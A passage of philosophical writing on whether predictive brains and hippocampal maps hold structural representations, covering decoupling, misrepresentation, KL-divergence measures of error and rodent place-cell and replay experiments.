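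A system produces an outcome robustly if it does so in response to different inputs and in a range of relevant conditions. For example, people reaching for a target correct their hand movement even when an experimenter shifts the target unnoticed during an eye movement. A ball that constantly shakes itself will also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it shakes the same way whatever its circumstances, and Shea sees nothing in its behavior that a representation would explain.

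Three processes can stabilise an outcome in living things:

- **Natural selection.** The outcome helped the organism's ancestors to survive or reproduce.
- **Persistence.** The outcome has helped this organism to stay alive. When an *E. coli* bacterium detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, it tumbles and swims off in a random new direction. This takes it out of danger often enough to keep it alive, so it is still there to tumble again.
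- **Learning from feedback.** The outcome has reinforced the behaviour that produced it. People wearing goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees at first miss a target by almost that much, but over a series of attempts they learn to hit it.

In each case, the outcome occurs now partly because of the effects of past outcomes of the same type, so the explanation doesn't require foresight. Shea adapts this idea from the philosopher Larry Wright but limits it to these processes, because Wright's formula also covers a gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes to mend it. For artefacts, deliberate design can replace this history.

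Task functions narrow down what a structure could be about. Suppose the robot's road has a steep hill, so that battery use no longer corresponds to distance. A robot that has to stop at the right depot needs values that match the distances, while one that has to charge its battery before setting out needs values that match the energy each trip will take. Two robots with identical values can therefore have different targets if their tasks differ.

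This also helps answer the suspicion that a model is only about its own input. The robot's values may match the readings of its distance counter as well as they match the road. Shea requires the match to explain success directly, which excludes a match that explains success only because its targets correspond to other things that explain it. The counter's readings help the robot deliver parcels only because they correspond to distances along the road, so of the two matches, only the one with the road counts.

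The answer works only if the task concerns something outside the system. If only an internal signal, such as a reward or low prediction error, stabilises a behaviour, someone could say that the system's task is to obtain that signal, and a match with its input might then explain its success directly. This is a serious difficulty for systems shaped only by feedback on their predictions, as text-trained models are for most of their training. It is less serious for animals, because natural selection and survival depend on what really happens. An animal that received every sign of having eaten, but no food, would starve. Gładziejewski likewise treats low prediction error as a means of staying alive.

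Even so, an animal's history usually leaves more than one candidate. A rat that returns to a corner where it once found food has reached the corner, eaten and stayed alive. Shea counts both reaching the corner and getting the food as task functions.

Active inference adds a complication because the prediction that guides an action may be false when the action starts. Someone running from a tiger, for example, predicts being somewhere safe. Gładziejewski compares this to putting a cross on a map to mark a destination instead of one's present position. The rest of the map still has to be accurate for the traveller to arrive. But the situation marked by the cross doesn't exist yet, so it can't be causing the traveller's movements.

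### Out of contact with the target

Facchin summarises Gładziejewski's two degrees of decoupling in terms of causal contact. A vehicle is weakly decoupled if it isn't in causal contact with its target, although the system that uses it may be. It is strongly decoupled if the whole system is out of causal contact with the target.

The philosopher Robert Cummins invented a car that illustrates weak decoupling. The driverless car has to get through a winding track without touching the sides. A card inside it has a slot whose bends match those of the track. As the car moves, cogs on its rear axle pull the card along, and a pin in the slot turns the front wheels. The wheels are on the track the whole time, but the bends of the track do not affect the bends of the slot.

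If the car starts from the right place, it steers correctly because distances along the card match distances along the track. Shea observes that the car would no longer be exploiting the relations along the card if it constantly detected its location and used that information to position the pin. Those relations would still match the track as well as before. So decoupling can be evidence of exploitation, since a system that gets no information from its target has to rely on something else.

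Gładziejewski makes a similar distinction with human maps, but calls the two cases partial and complete detachment. A walker using satellite navigation is partially detached from the city. She follows the map and prepares for turnings she can't see yet, while checking it against the streets in front of her. Someone in a flat in Europe who studies a map of Tokyo is completely detached. He can compare the distances between districts and prepare for a visit, but he can't use anything he sees from his window to correct the map. Partial detachment differs slightly from weak decoupling because it concerns what controls the action. The position marker on the walker's screen depends on where she is, so the device is in contact with the city even though its stored street plan isn't.

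In ordinary perception, a generative model works like the walker's device, because the senses keep correcting its predictions. Whether it can also work like the map of Tokyo is a more speculative question, according to Gładziejewski (2015).

### Imagery, possible actions and dreams

According to Gładziejewski and Miłkowski, a system that uses a structural representation offline changes the vehicle through its own internal processes, uses the result for some purpose, and succeeds to the extent that the changes resemble what would happen to the target. Rats may do this when they plan a route. The evidence Gładziejewski collected for generative models in general is less direct.

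Brain areas that are active in perception and action are also active when people imagine things or use concepts. Some researchers model this kind of thinking as a probabilistic simulation of causes in the world. Gładziejewski suggests that the higher levels of a generative model run the simulation and activate the lower levels by sending predictions down. This would explain the shared activity, but so would the replay of stored patterns. To support his suggestion, researchers would have to show that people solve problems better when what they imagine unfolds as the real events would.

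Other evidence concerns possible actions. Friston and colleagues and the neuroscientist Anil Seth propose that a generative model encodes how the sensory signal, and its precision, would change if the organism acted in various ways. The organism can then choose the action that would most reduce its uncertainty. Facchin notes that merely possible events have no causal powers, so a system that represents them must be strongly decoupled from them. But this makes strong decoupling rather easy to achieve. If you look at a cup and your brain predicts how the far side would look, you are in contact with the cup, though not with that possible view. The map of Tokyo is a more impressive case, because a person can use it when the city itself is far away.

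Dreams seem to be the best example of a model running on its own, but they might show only that a generative model can run offline, not that anyone uses it offline as a map. The psychiatrist Allan Hobson, Friston and colleagues propose that during REM sleep the brain uses its generative model to simulate situations without sensory input. This is supposed to simplify the model, for example by removing redundant parameters, so that it predicts better when the sleeper wakes. Gładziejewski, however, requires a representation to guide action while it is decoupled, and a sleeper isn't acting on the dream. If dreaming only prunes the model, it could be useful even if the events in the dream don't resemble any real ones.

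Gładziejewski himself concluded only that complete detachment was fairly likely. That seems a reasonable reading of this evidence.

### Two objections to decoupling

Gładziejewski reports that the philosopher Anthony Chemero denies that controlling behaviour offline is enough to make something a representation. Shea's rubbery arm, which gets a peg into a hole by shaking indiscriminately, could serve as an example. It needs no contact with the hole to work, and it contains nothing whose relations match the hole's position. It fails the intervention test because it has no internal map for an engineer to distort. Chemero's objection therefore counts only against someone who relies on decoupling alone, which Gładziejewski doesn't. Facchin's capacitor, which keeps an alarm ringing while toxic fumes disperse, is a greater problem for Gładziejewski because it combines decoupling with a resemblance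 in time.

Facchin also objects that a whole brain, dreaming or awake, is always in causal contact with the world and so can't be a decoupled vehicle. A defender could drop the decoupling requirement, but Facchin thinks this would be ad hoc and would let far too many things count as representations.

The objection may ask too much of decoupling. A globe is always in causal contact with the planet it represents, whose gravity holds it on the desk, but people can still use it to plan a voyage to Japan. They are working offline because, while they plan, the coast of Japan isn't affecting the part of the globe that shows it or how they use that part. If this is enough for decoupling, a brain can be decoupled from one part of the world at a time, even in waking life.

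Facchin could answer that the outlines on a globe stay the same whatever happens around it, whereas sensory input keeps changing the activity of a waking brain. The defender would then have to find patterns of activity that can run independently of the current input. But those patterns could be the vehicle, which would leave little reason to insist that the whole brain is the representation.

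## Misrepresentation, and errors a system can detect for itself

A street map with the station on the wrong side of the river is still a map of the town, and a theory of content has to allow for such mistakes. If a state represented whatever was there each time it occurred, it could never be wrong, and calling it a representation would add nothing to saying what caused it. Gładziejewski also requires that a system be able to detect its own errors, which is the last feature on his list. Facchin objects that this condition is unjustified, and answering him requires explaining what detecting errors has to do with representing.

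### The disjunction problem

Suppose cows regularly activate a state in an animal's brain, and on dark nights horses activate it too. We want to say the state represents cows and is wrong when a horse activates it. But if a state represents whatever regularly causes it, this one represents "cow or horse on a dark night" and is correct both times. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, finds the same problem in any theory that identifies representation with a correspondence between a state and a thing. If the correspondence exists, the representation is correct, and if it doesn't, there is no representation to be incorrect.

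The philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed that the mistaken cases depend on the correct ones. Horses wouldn't activate the state unless cows did, but cows would activate it even if horses never did. Bickhard's counterexample is a poison that mimics one of the body's neurotransmitters. The poison can trigger activity in a cell only because the neurotransmitter can, and the neurotransmitter could do so even if the poison couldn't, yet nothing in the cell represents either molecule.

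Chris Eliasmith and Marius Usher offer a statistical solution. Kiefer (2014), in *Chapter 8*, a commentary on Hohwy's book *The Predictive Mind*, explains that on their theories a state represents whatever it shares the most information with, averaged over all conditions. If someone mistakes a dog in a dark field for a sheep, the state may share more information with dogs in those conditions, but it shares more with sheep on average, so it wrongly represents a sheep. Hohwy connects this with prediction error, which he thinks misperception reduces in the short term but increases in the long term. The sheep hypothesis best explains the input at that moment, but it leads to false expectations about where the sheep and dogs are and makes the same mistake more likely the next evening.

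Each link in a causal chain adds noise, so a brain state should share more information with the retina than with the sheep. Kiefer raises this difficulty, which Eliasmith had already considered. Hohwy answers that a state deep in the hierarchy may covary better with a stable hidden cause than with the fast-changing activity of the sense organs. That may hold if the comparison is with the retina's state at a single moment. But if the brain learns about the sheep only through its input, no brain state can share more information with the sheep than with the whole history of that input. Shared information alone therefore doesn't show that the state is about sheep.

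### A wrong map and a wrong position

Gładziejewski distinguishes two ways to go wrong with a map. The map may be inaccurate, for example because it is badly out of date. Or the user may have an accurate map but be mistaken about where she is, for example thinking she is in Upper Manhattan when she is in Brooklyn.

A system with a generative model can go wrong in the same two ways. The system that gives a tiger a prior probability of 0.8 and a plush toy 0.2 has a wrong model if only a fifth of the tiger-like things it meets are really tigers. If the prior is right but a real tiger stays silent for three minutes, as one in eight will, the system's probability of a tiger falls to about 0.34, and it now favours the toy. In this second case the model is accurate and the system has followed Bayes' rule correctly, but it has misjudged its position on its map.

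Someone who keeps failing to reach her destination can't tell from the failure alone whether she has mistaken her position or has a faulty map. A predictive system faces the same ambiguity, but Gładziejewski thinks we can see how the system resolves it. If it changes its current hypothesis, as in those three minutes, it is treating the error as one of position. If it changes the model's parameters or simplifies the model, it is treating the error as one in the map. For instance, the system might hold its prior of 0.8 as firmly as if it had met eight tigers and two toys. If the next ten things are two tigers and eight toys, the totals are ten of each, and the prior falls to 0.5.

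The system can also make the wrong correction. A walker who redraws her map of Manhattan because she is lost in Brooklyn will ruin a good map, and a run of unusually quiet tigers could spoil an accurate prior. Kiefer and Hohwy describe how a model with several levels can make this less likely. If a dog's barks start to come from a new direction, a model that includes the owner's habit of walking the dog can revise its estimate of the dog's position quickly when the owner is around, and more slowly when the dog should be in its pen or traffic makes the barks hard to locate.

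### Bickhard's demand

Bickhard requires both that a representation can be wrong and that the system that has it can, at least potentially, detect the error. Fodor's solution lets an outside observer, who can see both the horse and the animal's brain, say that an error has occurred, but the animal can't check whether its response to horses depends on its response to cows. Theories that explain content by evolutionary history have the same limitation, because a frog that snaps at a pebble can't consult the history of frogs and flies to discover its mistake.

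Bickhard's alternative starts from what the animal can do next. A frog that sees a fly may flick out its tongue, but if it also sees the shadow of a hawk, it may do better to jump into the water. To select an action, it needs an internal indication of which actions are available and what each would lead to. If the indicated result is an event in the world, the frog already has to represent that event, and the explanation is circular. So Bickhard makes the result another internal state, such as the one that normally follows swallowing a fly. If the frog snaps at a pebble, that state doesn't occur. Its absence is a fact about the frog's internal workings and can affect what the frog does next without representing anything. But the state would have occurred only if the surroundings had been suitable, so the frog's expectation presupposed something false about them.

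Prediction error seems to meet this demand. Gładziejewski argues that someone who mistakes a tiger for a toy and tries to hug it will receive input very different from what they predicted, and that the brain can then revise its hypothesis, just as a walker learns that a map is wrong by getting lost.

Bickhard argues that a system must be able to detect errors in its representations, because something can be correct for a system only if it can also be incorrect for that system. That seems too strong if it means that the system must be able to discover each error. A man who can't distinguish red from green may be wrong about which tomatoes are ripe, even if he can't find out by himself. Bickhard's better argument is that a system can generally learn a representation only if its mistakes can guide its later activity. Otherwise, someone or something must have built the representation in.

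This also helps with Facchin's capacitor, which keeps an alarm ringing while toxic fumes disperse. The timer he added to cut short false alarms doesn't change the capacitor, so the device will make the same mistake next time. If repeated errors gradually changed how long the capacitor held its charge, the device would be correcting something like a map. A defender could require this kind of correction. That would exclude Facchin's device, but also any accurate structure that an animal inherits and never revises.

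### Measuring the error

Kiefer and Hohwy want a measure of misrepresentation that is available to the system. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they differ. One distribution is the system's current estimate of the hidden causes, q(h). The other is the posterior, p(h | e), that its own generative model implies given the evidence e. The divergence is

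KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(h) × ln[q(h) / p(h | e)]

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. With natural logarithms, the result is in units called nats.

Suppose the system with the prior of 0.8 has heard nothing for a minute. Its model implies a probability of 0.67 for a tiger and 0.33 for a toy, but for some reason its current estimate is 0.1 for a tiger and 0.9 for a toy. The divergence is

0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.67) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.33) ≈ −0.19 + 0.90 = 0.71 nats

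If the system had to know the posterior to calculate this, it could simply adopt the posterior as its estimate. In realistic cases it can't calculate the posterior, because that requires p(e), the total probability of the evidence under every hypothesis. It can, however, calculate a related quantity, free energy, from its estimate and the joint probability of each hypothesis with the evidence. Here, those joint probabilities are 0.4 for a silent tiger and 0.198 for a silent toy:

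0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.198) ≈ −0.14 + 1.36 = 1.22 nats

Free energy equals the divergence plus the surprise, −ln p(e). The model gave the silent minute a probability of 0.598, so the surprise is about 0.51 nats. Adding the divergence of 0.71 nats gives a free energy of 1.22 nats. Changing the estimate can't change the surprise, since the minute has already passed. So any change to the estimate that lowers the free energy must lower the divergence by the same amount.

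| Estimate for tiger | Divergence | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 0.67 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.51 | 0.66 |

A divergence of zero means only that the estimate agrees with the model. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore add an external measure, which is the divergence between the model's posterior and c(h), the probabilities that the actual causes determine. An outside observer could in principle calculate this second divergence, though finding c would be hard in practice.

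The two measures can rank estimates in opposite order. Suppose that only a fifth of tiger-like things are tigers, so that the correct probability after a silent minute is 0.11. An estimate of 0.67 has an internal divergence of zero because it matches the model's posterior, but it is 0.87 nats from the correct probability. By the same formula, the estimate of 0.1, which the internal measure rates as the worst in the table, is less than 0.001 nats from the correct probability. A system that moved from 0.1 to 0.67 would reduce its internal error but move further from the correct probability.

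The external measure also works only for averages. If there is definitely a tiger in the grass, and c gives the toy a probability of zero, the divergence is infinite for any model that gives the toy a probability above zero. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that even a very probable hypothesis is sometimes false, and hope only for a model that usually gives high probability to the true causes.

### False models in the long run

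The main objection is that a system will not detect that its model is false if the model predicts the evidence well. The usual reply is that false hypotheses predict the evidence less well on average, so, in Kiefer and Hohwy's words, the internal measure is "very likely over time to track the external one".

This reply works in the example, although the surprise exposes the false prior, not the divergence. When tigers make up a fifth of tiger-like things, the first minute is silent in 89.2% of encounters. The system with the false prior assigns silence a probability of 0.598, so its average surprise over that minute is about 0.557 nats per encounter. A system with the right prior averages about 0.342. The difference, 0.215 nats, is also a Kullback–Leibler divergence, but between the true and the predicted distributions of the input. The chapter *Shannon Entropy and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*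 describes this link between relative entropy and expected log-likelihood. After 20 encounters, the expected advantage of the right prior is about 4.3 nats, which corresponds to odds of roughly 70 to 1.

But the system can't use the size of its surprise to detect that it is wrong, because even the right prior leaves 0.342 nats of irreducible surprise. It has to try a different prior and find that the new one does better. If its model doesn't include the true hypothesis, the system may go on treating avoidable error as noise.

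Evidence gathered over a longer period also helps with disjunctive hypotheses. Suppose that tigers make up four fifths of tiger-like things, and that a simple system has a single hypothesis, "tiger-or-toy", which gives silence a probability of 0.598 in every minute. This is exactly right for the first minute. But the system gives ten silent minutes in a row a probability of about 0.006, while the true probability is about 0.18, because most toys stay silent for that long. Kiefer and Hohwy make the same point about dogs and sheep. They argue that a system with only a lumped hypothesis, unlike one that is undecided between two hypotheses, misrepresents the world as simpler than it is. They conclude that there is no deep difference between ignorance and misrepresentation of this kind.

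The reply fails when the false hypothesis and the true one predict the same input. Suppose a hunter has hidden a loudspeaker on a ledge that the creature can neither see nor reach. The loudspeaker plays roars exactly as often as a tiger living there would roar, and the creature concludes that a tiger lives on the ledge. Whatever the creature does, both hypotheses give its input the same probability, so the average difference in surprise is zero, and the total stays at zero however many encounters there are.

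Kiefer and Hohwy admit that two very different networks of causes could in principle produce the same sensory input, so they reject an older measure of misrepresentation, from Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, that depends only on the input. But they think the chance of two such networks producing the same input in real cases is negligible. That is plausible for an exact imitation of a tiger but less plausible for the direction of causes, since a creature that only watches deer and monkeys can never find out which disturbs the other.

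Gładziejewski's own definition of representational error does not clearly count the loudspeaker case as an error. He says a system errs when it selects a hypothesis whose place in the model doesn't correspond to the place of the real cause and, as a result, its actions fail to keep prediction error low on average. The creature's tiger hypothesis meets the first condition but not the second. If both are necessary, the creature hasn't made an error, and its hypothesis starts to look as if it means "tiger or loudspeaker", which brings back the disjunction problem.

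Kiefer addresses a similar difficulty, that some mistakes happen never to cause further prediction error. He proposes to count a perception as mistaken if it increases the risk of such error, given how the world actually is. In reply, Hohwy accepts that something like this is tempting, and mentions Eliasmith's case of a mistake followed at once by death. Someone who hugs a tiger may die before accumulating much prediction error, but their hypothesis would have caused plenty had they survived. Whether the proposal covers the loudspeaker case depends on which possibilities count. The creature's hypothesis was risky if it could have climbed to the ledge on a different day, but not if nothing like it could ever get there. Hohwy says that much work is needed to make these distinctions clear.

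It seems better to drop the second condition and allow errors that the system can't detect. A street map that misplaces a locked courtyard is still inaccurate there, even if no walker ever enters the courtyard. Likewise, the creature was wrong about the ledge because there was no tiger on it. But that explanation works only if the hypothesis was about tigers, and prediction error gives no reason to think it was, since the error would be the same whether or not the hypothesis was about tigers.

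### What an error signal is about

A large prediction error doesn't always mean that the system was mistaken. For the system with the prior of 0.8, a roar in the first minute is more surprising than silence, yet it confirms the hypothesis the system already favoured. Kiefer suggests that some of the prediction error signal may concern what perception has not yet settled, which would make it a sign of incompleteness rather than error. Gładziejewski notes that an action can fail even when the system has represented the world correctly, if the system miscalculates the difference between its predicted and actual input.

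A system that has made a mistake can respond to the error signal without treating it as being about the world. For Bickhard's frog, it is enough that an internal state failed to occur. In Wiese's terms, the mathematical content of an error signal is a weighted difference between two quantities. Whether it also has a cognitive content, such as "that was no toy", depends on what those quantities are about. Likewise, the penalty that trains a language model is a function of the probability the model gave to the next token, whatever the text was about.

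Kiefer and Hohwy say explicitly that error presupposes content. One person can contradict another only if both have said something, and a prediction can conflict with a lower level of the hierarchy, or with the facts, only if it already has conditions under which it would be true. For them, that content comes from the prediction's place in a network whose structure resembles the world's. Kirchhoff and Robertson (2018), in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, argue that the Kullback–Leibler divergence can't measure misrepresentation, because it amounts to a measure of covariance, and facts about covariance don't entail facts about content. They are right that the divergence can't give estimates content, since the same formula applies to a pair of loaded dice, which represent nothing. But if structural resemblance already gave the system's estimates content, the divergence could measure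 how far an estimate departs from what the model implies.

So a system can detect an error without treating the signal as being about tigers, but the detection counts as correcting a representation only if the system uses the signal in a particular way. An ordinary thermostat switches on the furnace when the room is colder than the set temperature, but the thermostat itself stays the same. When the creature hears an unexpected roar, it changes the probability it assigns to a tiger, which changes what it predicts about the deer and whether it crosses the clearing. Repeated errors change the model it will use next time, much as people revise maps that turn out to be inaccurate. But a creature whose model concerned only patterns of stripes and roars could make all the same corrections.

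## Hippocampal maps and their counterparts in neural networks

The creature in the jungle is invented, but neuroscientists can look for maps in the brains of rats and mice. Williams says that perhaps the most famous example of a structural representation is in the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the brain that is important for memory and navigation. Experimenters can now alter hippocampal activity as well as record it.

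### Place cells, grid cells and the map hypothesis

In the 1940s the psychologist Edward Tolman argued that rats navigate with a "cognitive map", because rats that knew a maze could take shortcuts to food and find new routes when he blocked the old ones. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described neurons in the rat hippocampus that fire mainly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings. These neurons are called place cells, and the region where one fires is its place field. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map* (1978) that place cells together form a model of the space around the animal, which lets it find its way without relying on any particular sight or smell. In 2005 Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in the neighbouring entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular triangular lattice across the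 floor.

Nalluru, Glitz and colleagues (2026), in *The hippocampus as a generative model*, connect this map with predictive theories of the brain. They interpret place-cell activity as the brain's estimate of a hidden cause, because a rat can't sense its location directly and has to infer it from walls, smells and its own movements. They also point to splitter cells, which fire differently in the same stretch of corridor depending on which way the rat is about to turn. The input from the corridor is much the same each time, so something else must explain the difference.

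### Why philosophers look at relations between cells

A single place cell looks like a receptor, since its firing indicates where the rat is, much as a frog's bug detector indicates a bug. Shea therefore finds the structural representation in the relations between place cells. As Williams explains, cells with adjacent place fields tend to have strong excitatory connections, so they tend to be active together. The pattern of co-activation matches the pattern of adjacency between places.

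Suppose a rat lives in a ring-shaped corridor with six places, A to F, each one metre from the next. The rat is at A, and food is at C. If activity spreads from the cell for A along the connections between cells, it reaches the cell for C in two steps through B and in four steps through F, E and D. A mechanism that picks the route by which activity first reaches the cell for C will send the rat past B. This mechanism would work only because the connections match the corridor. If a stray connection joined A directly to C, the rat would try to walk through a wall. Williams cites several models of route planning that use co-activation in roughly this way, with the network running offline.

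Place cells also change their fields, a process called remapping. Nalluru and colleagues describe how a rat's place cells take up new fields when it enters a sufficiently different room, so two cells with neighbouring fields in one room may not have them in the next. A smaller change, such as replacing black walls with white ones, may alter how strongly the cells fire but not where. Because a cell has no permanent location, its firing carries little information for the rest of the brain unless the brain also registers which map is active. Remapping also makes the vehicle harder to identify. The vehicle is probably a set of co-activation patterns, one for each environment, since it can't be a single fixed pattern.

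The activity also reflects the animal's goal, not just the layout. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded rats in a maze that let them test a cell's preferred direction at each choice point. Many cells fired more when the rat was heading towards a certain spot. These spots clustered near the goal, and when the experimenters changed the goal, they moved towards the new one. Such a code could guide action, but perhaps more like a signpost than a map, since an animal can follow a signpost without comparing routes.

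### Paths to places where the rat is not

When a rat pauses or sleeps, its place cells sometimes fire in rapid sequences that trace a path through places where the rat isn't. Neuroscientists call this replay. It usually accompanies sharp-wave ripples, bursts of fast electrical oscillation in the hippocampus that typically last less than a tenth of a second.

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, put four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells. On each trial, a rat had to search for liquid chocolate in an unpredictable well, then return to a "home" well that always had some. The home well was in a new location on the second day. For the first 19 trials each day, the unpredictable well was never the same twice, so every trip home started from a new place. Pfeiffer and Foster recorded between 103 and 250 active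 hippocampal neurons per session and worked out which location their activity corresponded to.

The researchers found 2,028 sequences that traced smooth paths across the arena while the rat stood still. The paths were 40 cm to 2 m long but lasted about a tenth of a second on average. Some smoothness was guaranteed because the researchers kept only sequences that met criteria for length, duration and smoothness, so they tested how often chance produced such paths. In one test they shuffled which cell had which place field, and in another they shifted the fields. Every sequence passed both tests at the 2% level. This is good evidence that the cells' relations in time match relations in space, even when the rat's movement isn't producing the order.

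Sequences that began away from home ended at the home well more often than anywhere else. Wells where the rat had spent more time didn't show the same excess, so familiarity can't explain it. The sequences also matched the path the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken, including on the first 19 trials. When the rat was about to go somewhere other than home, they matched the path there and represented home less.

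This is a promising case of decoupling for Gładziejewski's purposes, although the rat was still in the arena. But Pfeiffer and Foster only recorded activity, so they couldn't show that the sequences caused the rats to choose their paths. A decision made elsewhere in the brain might have produced both the sequences and the choices. The arena also had no barriers, and a rat needs less of a map to go straight to a remembered spot than to find a route around walls.

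### Making place cells fire in the wrong place

*Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior* (Robinson, Descamps and colleagues, 2020) tested whether place cells affect behaviour by using light to activate chosen neurons in mice. Each mouse ran on a wheel with its head fixed to move along a two-metre virtual track. It got sugar water if it waited for three seconds and licked at least three times in a zone that began at 160 cm. At 105 cm, the experimenters activated place cells with fields in the reward zone, place cells with fields near the start of the track, or neurons that weren't place cells.

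Activating reward-zone cells immediately made the mice lick more, while they were still well short of the reward (p = 0.0098, 12 sessions in 8 mice). On average, only about 15 of these cells responded. The other two kinds of stimulation didn't increase licking there, although targeting cells that weren't place cells activated more neurons. The researchers estimated that one or two of the reward-zone cells may have coded for reward instead of location.

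This shows that place cells have a causal role, but a receptor could have the same effect. If firing in the reward zone simply triggers licking, then making those cells fire early will cause early licking, and the layout of the other fields needn't matter. The result for the start-zone cells is harder to explain this way. After stimulation of those cells, mice spent more time beyond the reward zone, as if they thought they had further to go. The start zone is centred about 35 cm along the track, 125 cm short of the reward zone. A mouse whose estimate of its position jumped back to 35 cm when it was at 105 cm would expect the reward zone at 230 cm, beyond the end of the track. Robinson and colleagues suggest that on some trials the mice were tracking their own movement and that the stimulation set this tracking back to an earlier point. They propose using a longer track to measure where the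 mice stop.

The stimulation seems to have mainly changed where the mice thought they were on their map, rather than the map itself. As a side effect, though, place fields across the network had shifted towards the middle of the track afterwards, and mice tended to lick less in the reward zone in sessions where the fields moved further from it. This correlation was weak, with the shift accounting for about 12% of the variation in licking over 41 sessions, and the experimenters didn't control the shift.

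### Does replay guide the next choice?

Researchers have long disagreed about what replay is for. *The content of hippocampal "replay"* (Pfeiffer, 2018) lists three possibilities: replay may consolidate memories, retrieve them to guide behaviour, or merely reflect groups of cells that were already connected. Retrieval to guide behaviour fits Gładziejewski's account best. Another review, *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018), found support for roles in both memory and decision making.

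Some later results count against the idea that replay serves planning. Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues (2021), in *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan*, designed a task in which rats tended to replay paths just before a choice that depended on memory. The replayed paths didn't reliably match the choice. They favoured locations of past rewards and places the rats hadn't visited recently, which is consistent with replay keeping memories from fading. In *Enhanced Reactivation of Remapping Place Cells during Aversive Learning* (2023), the vast majority of replay occurred while rats waited at the main reward site between trials, and very little occurred where they had to choose an arm of the maze.

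In *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations*, Deceuninck and Kloosterman (2024) detected ripples as they began and cut them short with an electrical pulse. In the first of three tasks, five rats visited four arms of an eight-arm maze and then had to visit only the other four. They did this without a mistake in 68% of trials with disrupted ripples, 73% with a delayed pulse that spared the ripple, and 72% with no pulse. The differences were not statistically significant, and two further tasks, each with five rats, gave similar results. Deceuninck and Kloosterman conclude that awake ripples probably affect memory over hours or longer.

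Their results don't rule out a role for ripples in planning. The 99% confidence interval for the disrupted trials ran from 57% to 77%, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The pulse also came late, after about a third of a long ripple and more than half of a shorter one. And the disruption didn't impair any of the tasks, so the study itself doesn't show that it was strong enough to matter. The laboratory had, however, previously impaired spatial memory by using the same method to disrupt ripples after learning.

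Evidence for consolidation is easier to find than evidence against planning. *Offline generative network reconfiguration guides insight-like accelerated learning by assimilation into schema* reports that disrupting ripples during sleep or rest after training interfered with rapid learning in four rats. But replay may support both consolidation and planning at different times. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues found in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation* (2023) that people's replay of possible future paths before a choice was stronger when planning was more useful. After people learned the outcome, replay favoured paths they had taken less often.

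A 2025 preprint, *Hippocampal reactivation of planned trajectories is required for effective goal choice*, describes two versions of a memory task for rats in the same arena. In one, the rats had to locate the goal relative to the room. In the other, they could locate it relative to their own bodies. Inactivating the hippocampus with light while the rats were deciding impaired their performance only in the first version. This is evidence that hippocampal activity plays a role in using a map to choose. It doesn't show that the choice depended on which path the cells represented, because the light suppressed the activity altogether.

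If replay only consolidates memories, the hippocampus might still contain a structural representation. Activity during movement could guide the rat, and replay could help keep the map accurate. But we would lose the clearest example of the map guiding a choice offline.

### Has anyone distorted the map?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's test for exploited resemblance requires distorting the map by degrees to see how well the animal still finds its way, which none of these experiments does. Disrupting ripples removes activity, and moving a mouse's estimated position leaves the map largely unchanged. Researchers have also trained rats to produce more replay, but *Neurofeedback training can modulate task-relevant memory replay rate in rats* (2024) reports that the content of the replay stayed the same.

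An experiment from Loren Frank's laboratory comes closer, because it disturbed the relations among place cells more than the cells' own fields. As a rat runs, its place cells normally fire in sequence within each cycle of the theta rhythm, an oscillation of about eight cycles a second. The researchers disrupted this timing with light pulses triggered by the rhythm. Place fields and replay survived, but the rats became worse at the more demanding part of a spatial task. If each cell were simply a receptor for its location, the rats should have performed normally. But the pulses scrambled the order of firing rather than distorting the map by degrees, for example by making two distant places look close, and the extra activity they caused might have interfered with learning in some other way.

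Nalluru and colleagues describe a technique that biases what people replay. Experimenters pair sounds or other cues with particular memories, then present the cues again while the person rests. In one experiment, people then became more accurate at inferring the value of an outcome, but no better at tasks that drew directly on what they had experienced. This suggests that replay can help combine memories into something new. However, the technique varies which memories the brain replays, not how well the brain's map matches the world.

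### A map of distances or a record of transitions

Calling the hippocampus a map may also overstate how much geometry it represents. In the ring-shaped corridor, the connections recorded only which places were next to each other. A rat could use this graph to choose the shorter way round. A metric map would also contain distances and angles. If the six places form a regular hexagon with sides of one metre, D is three metres from A along the corridor but only two metres in a straight line. If someone opened a passage through the middle, a rat with a metric map could head straight across, while a rat with only the graph would first have to learn which places it connected.

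Tolman's shortcuts therefore seem to favour a metric map, but a rat might take a shortcut because it can see a landmark near the food. Animals also may not always need the hippocampus to take new routes. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* (2023) reports that animals took new paths to an unchanging goal while the hippocampus was not functioning.

Another possibility is that the relations among place cells reflect the animal's habits. Nalluru and colleagues discuss the successor representation, a theory that explains many properties of place and grid cells by how soon the animal is likely to reach each place from where it is now. Suppose the rat always runs from A to B and on round the ring, and a place's value is multiplied by 0.8 for each step the rat takes to reach it. B and F are both one metre from A, but from A, B has a value of 0.8 and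 F has a value of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

A graph or a set of expected visits can still be a structural representation, just as an underground railway diagram is still a map. But which account is correct affects what the rat represents. A rat with a metric map represents the room, but if the relations among its cells match the usual order of its experiences, it arguably represents only that order. Researchers could test this by making the rat run the other way round an unchanged corridor. Relations based on the rat's habit would then favour F over B instead of B over F, while relations based on the layout would stay the same.

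### Grid-like units in navigation networks

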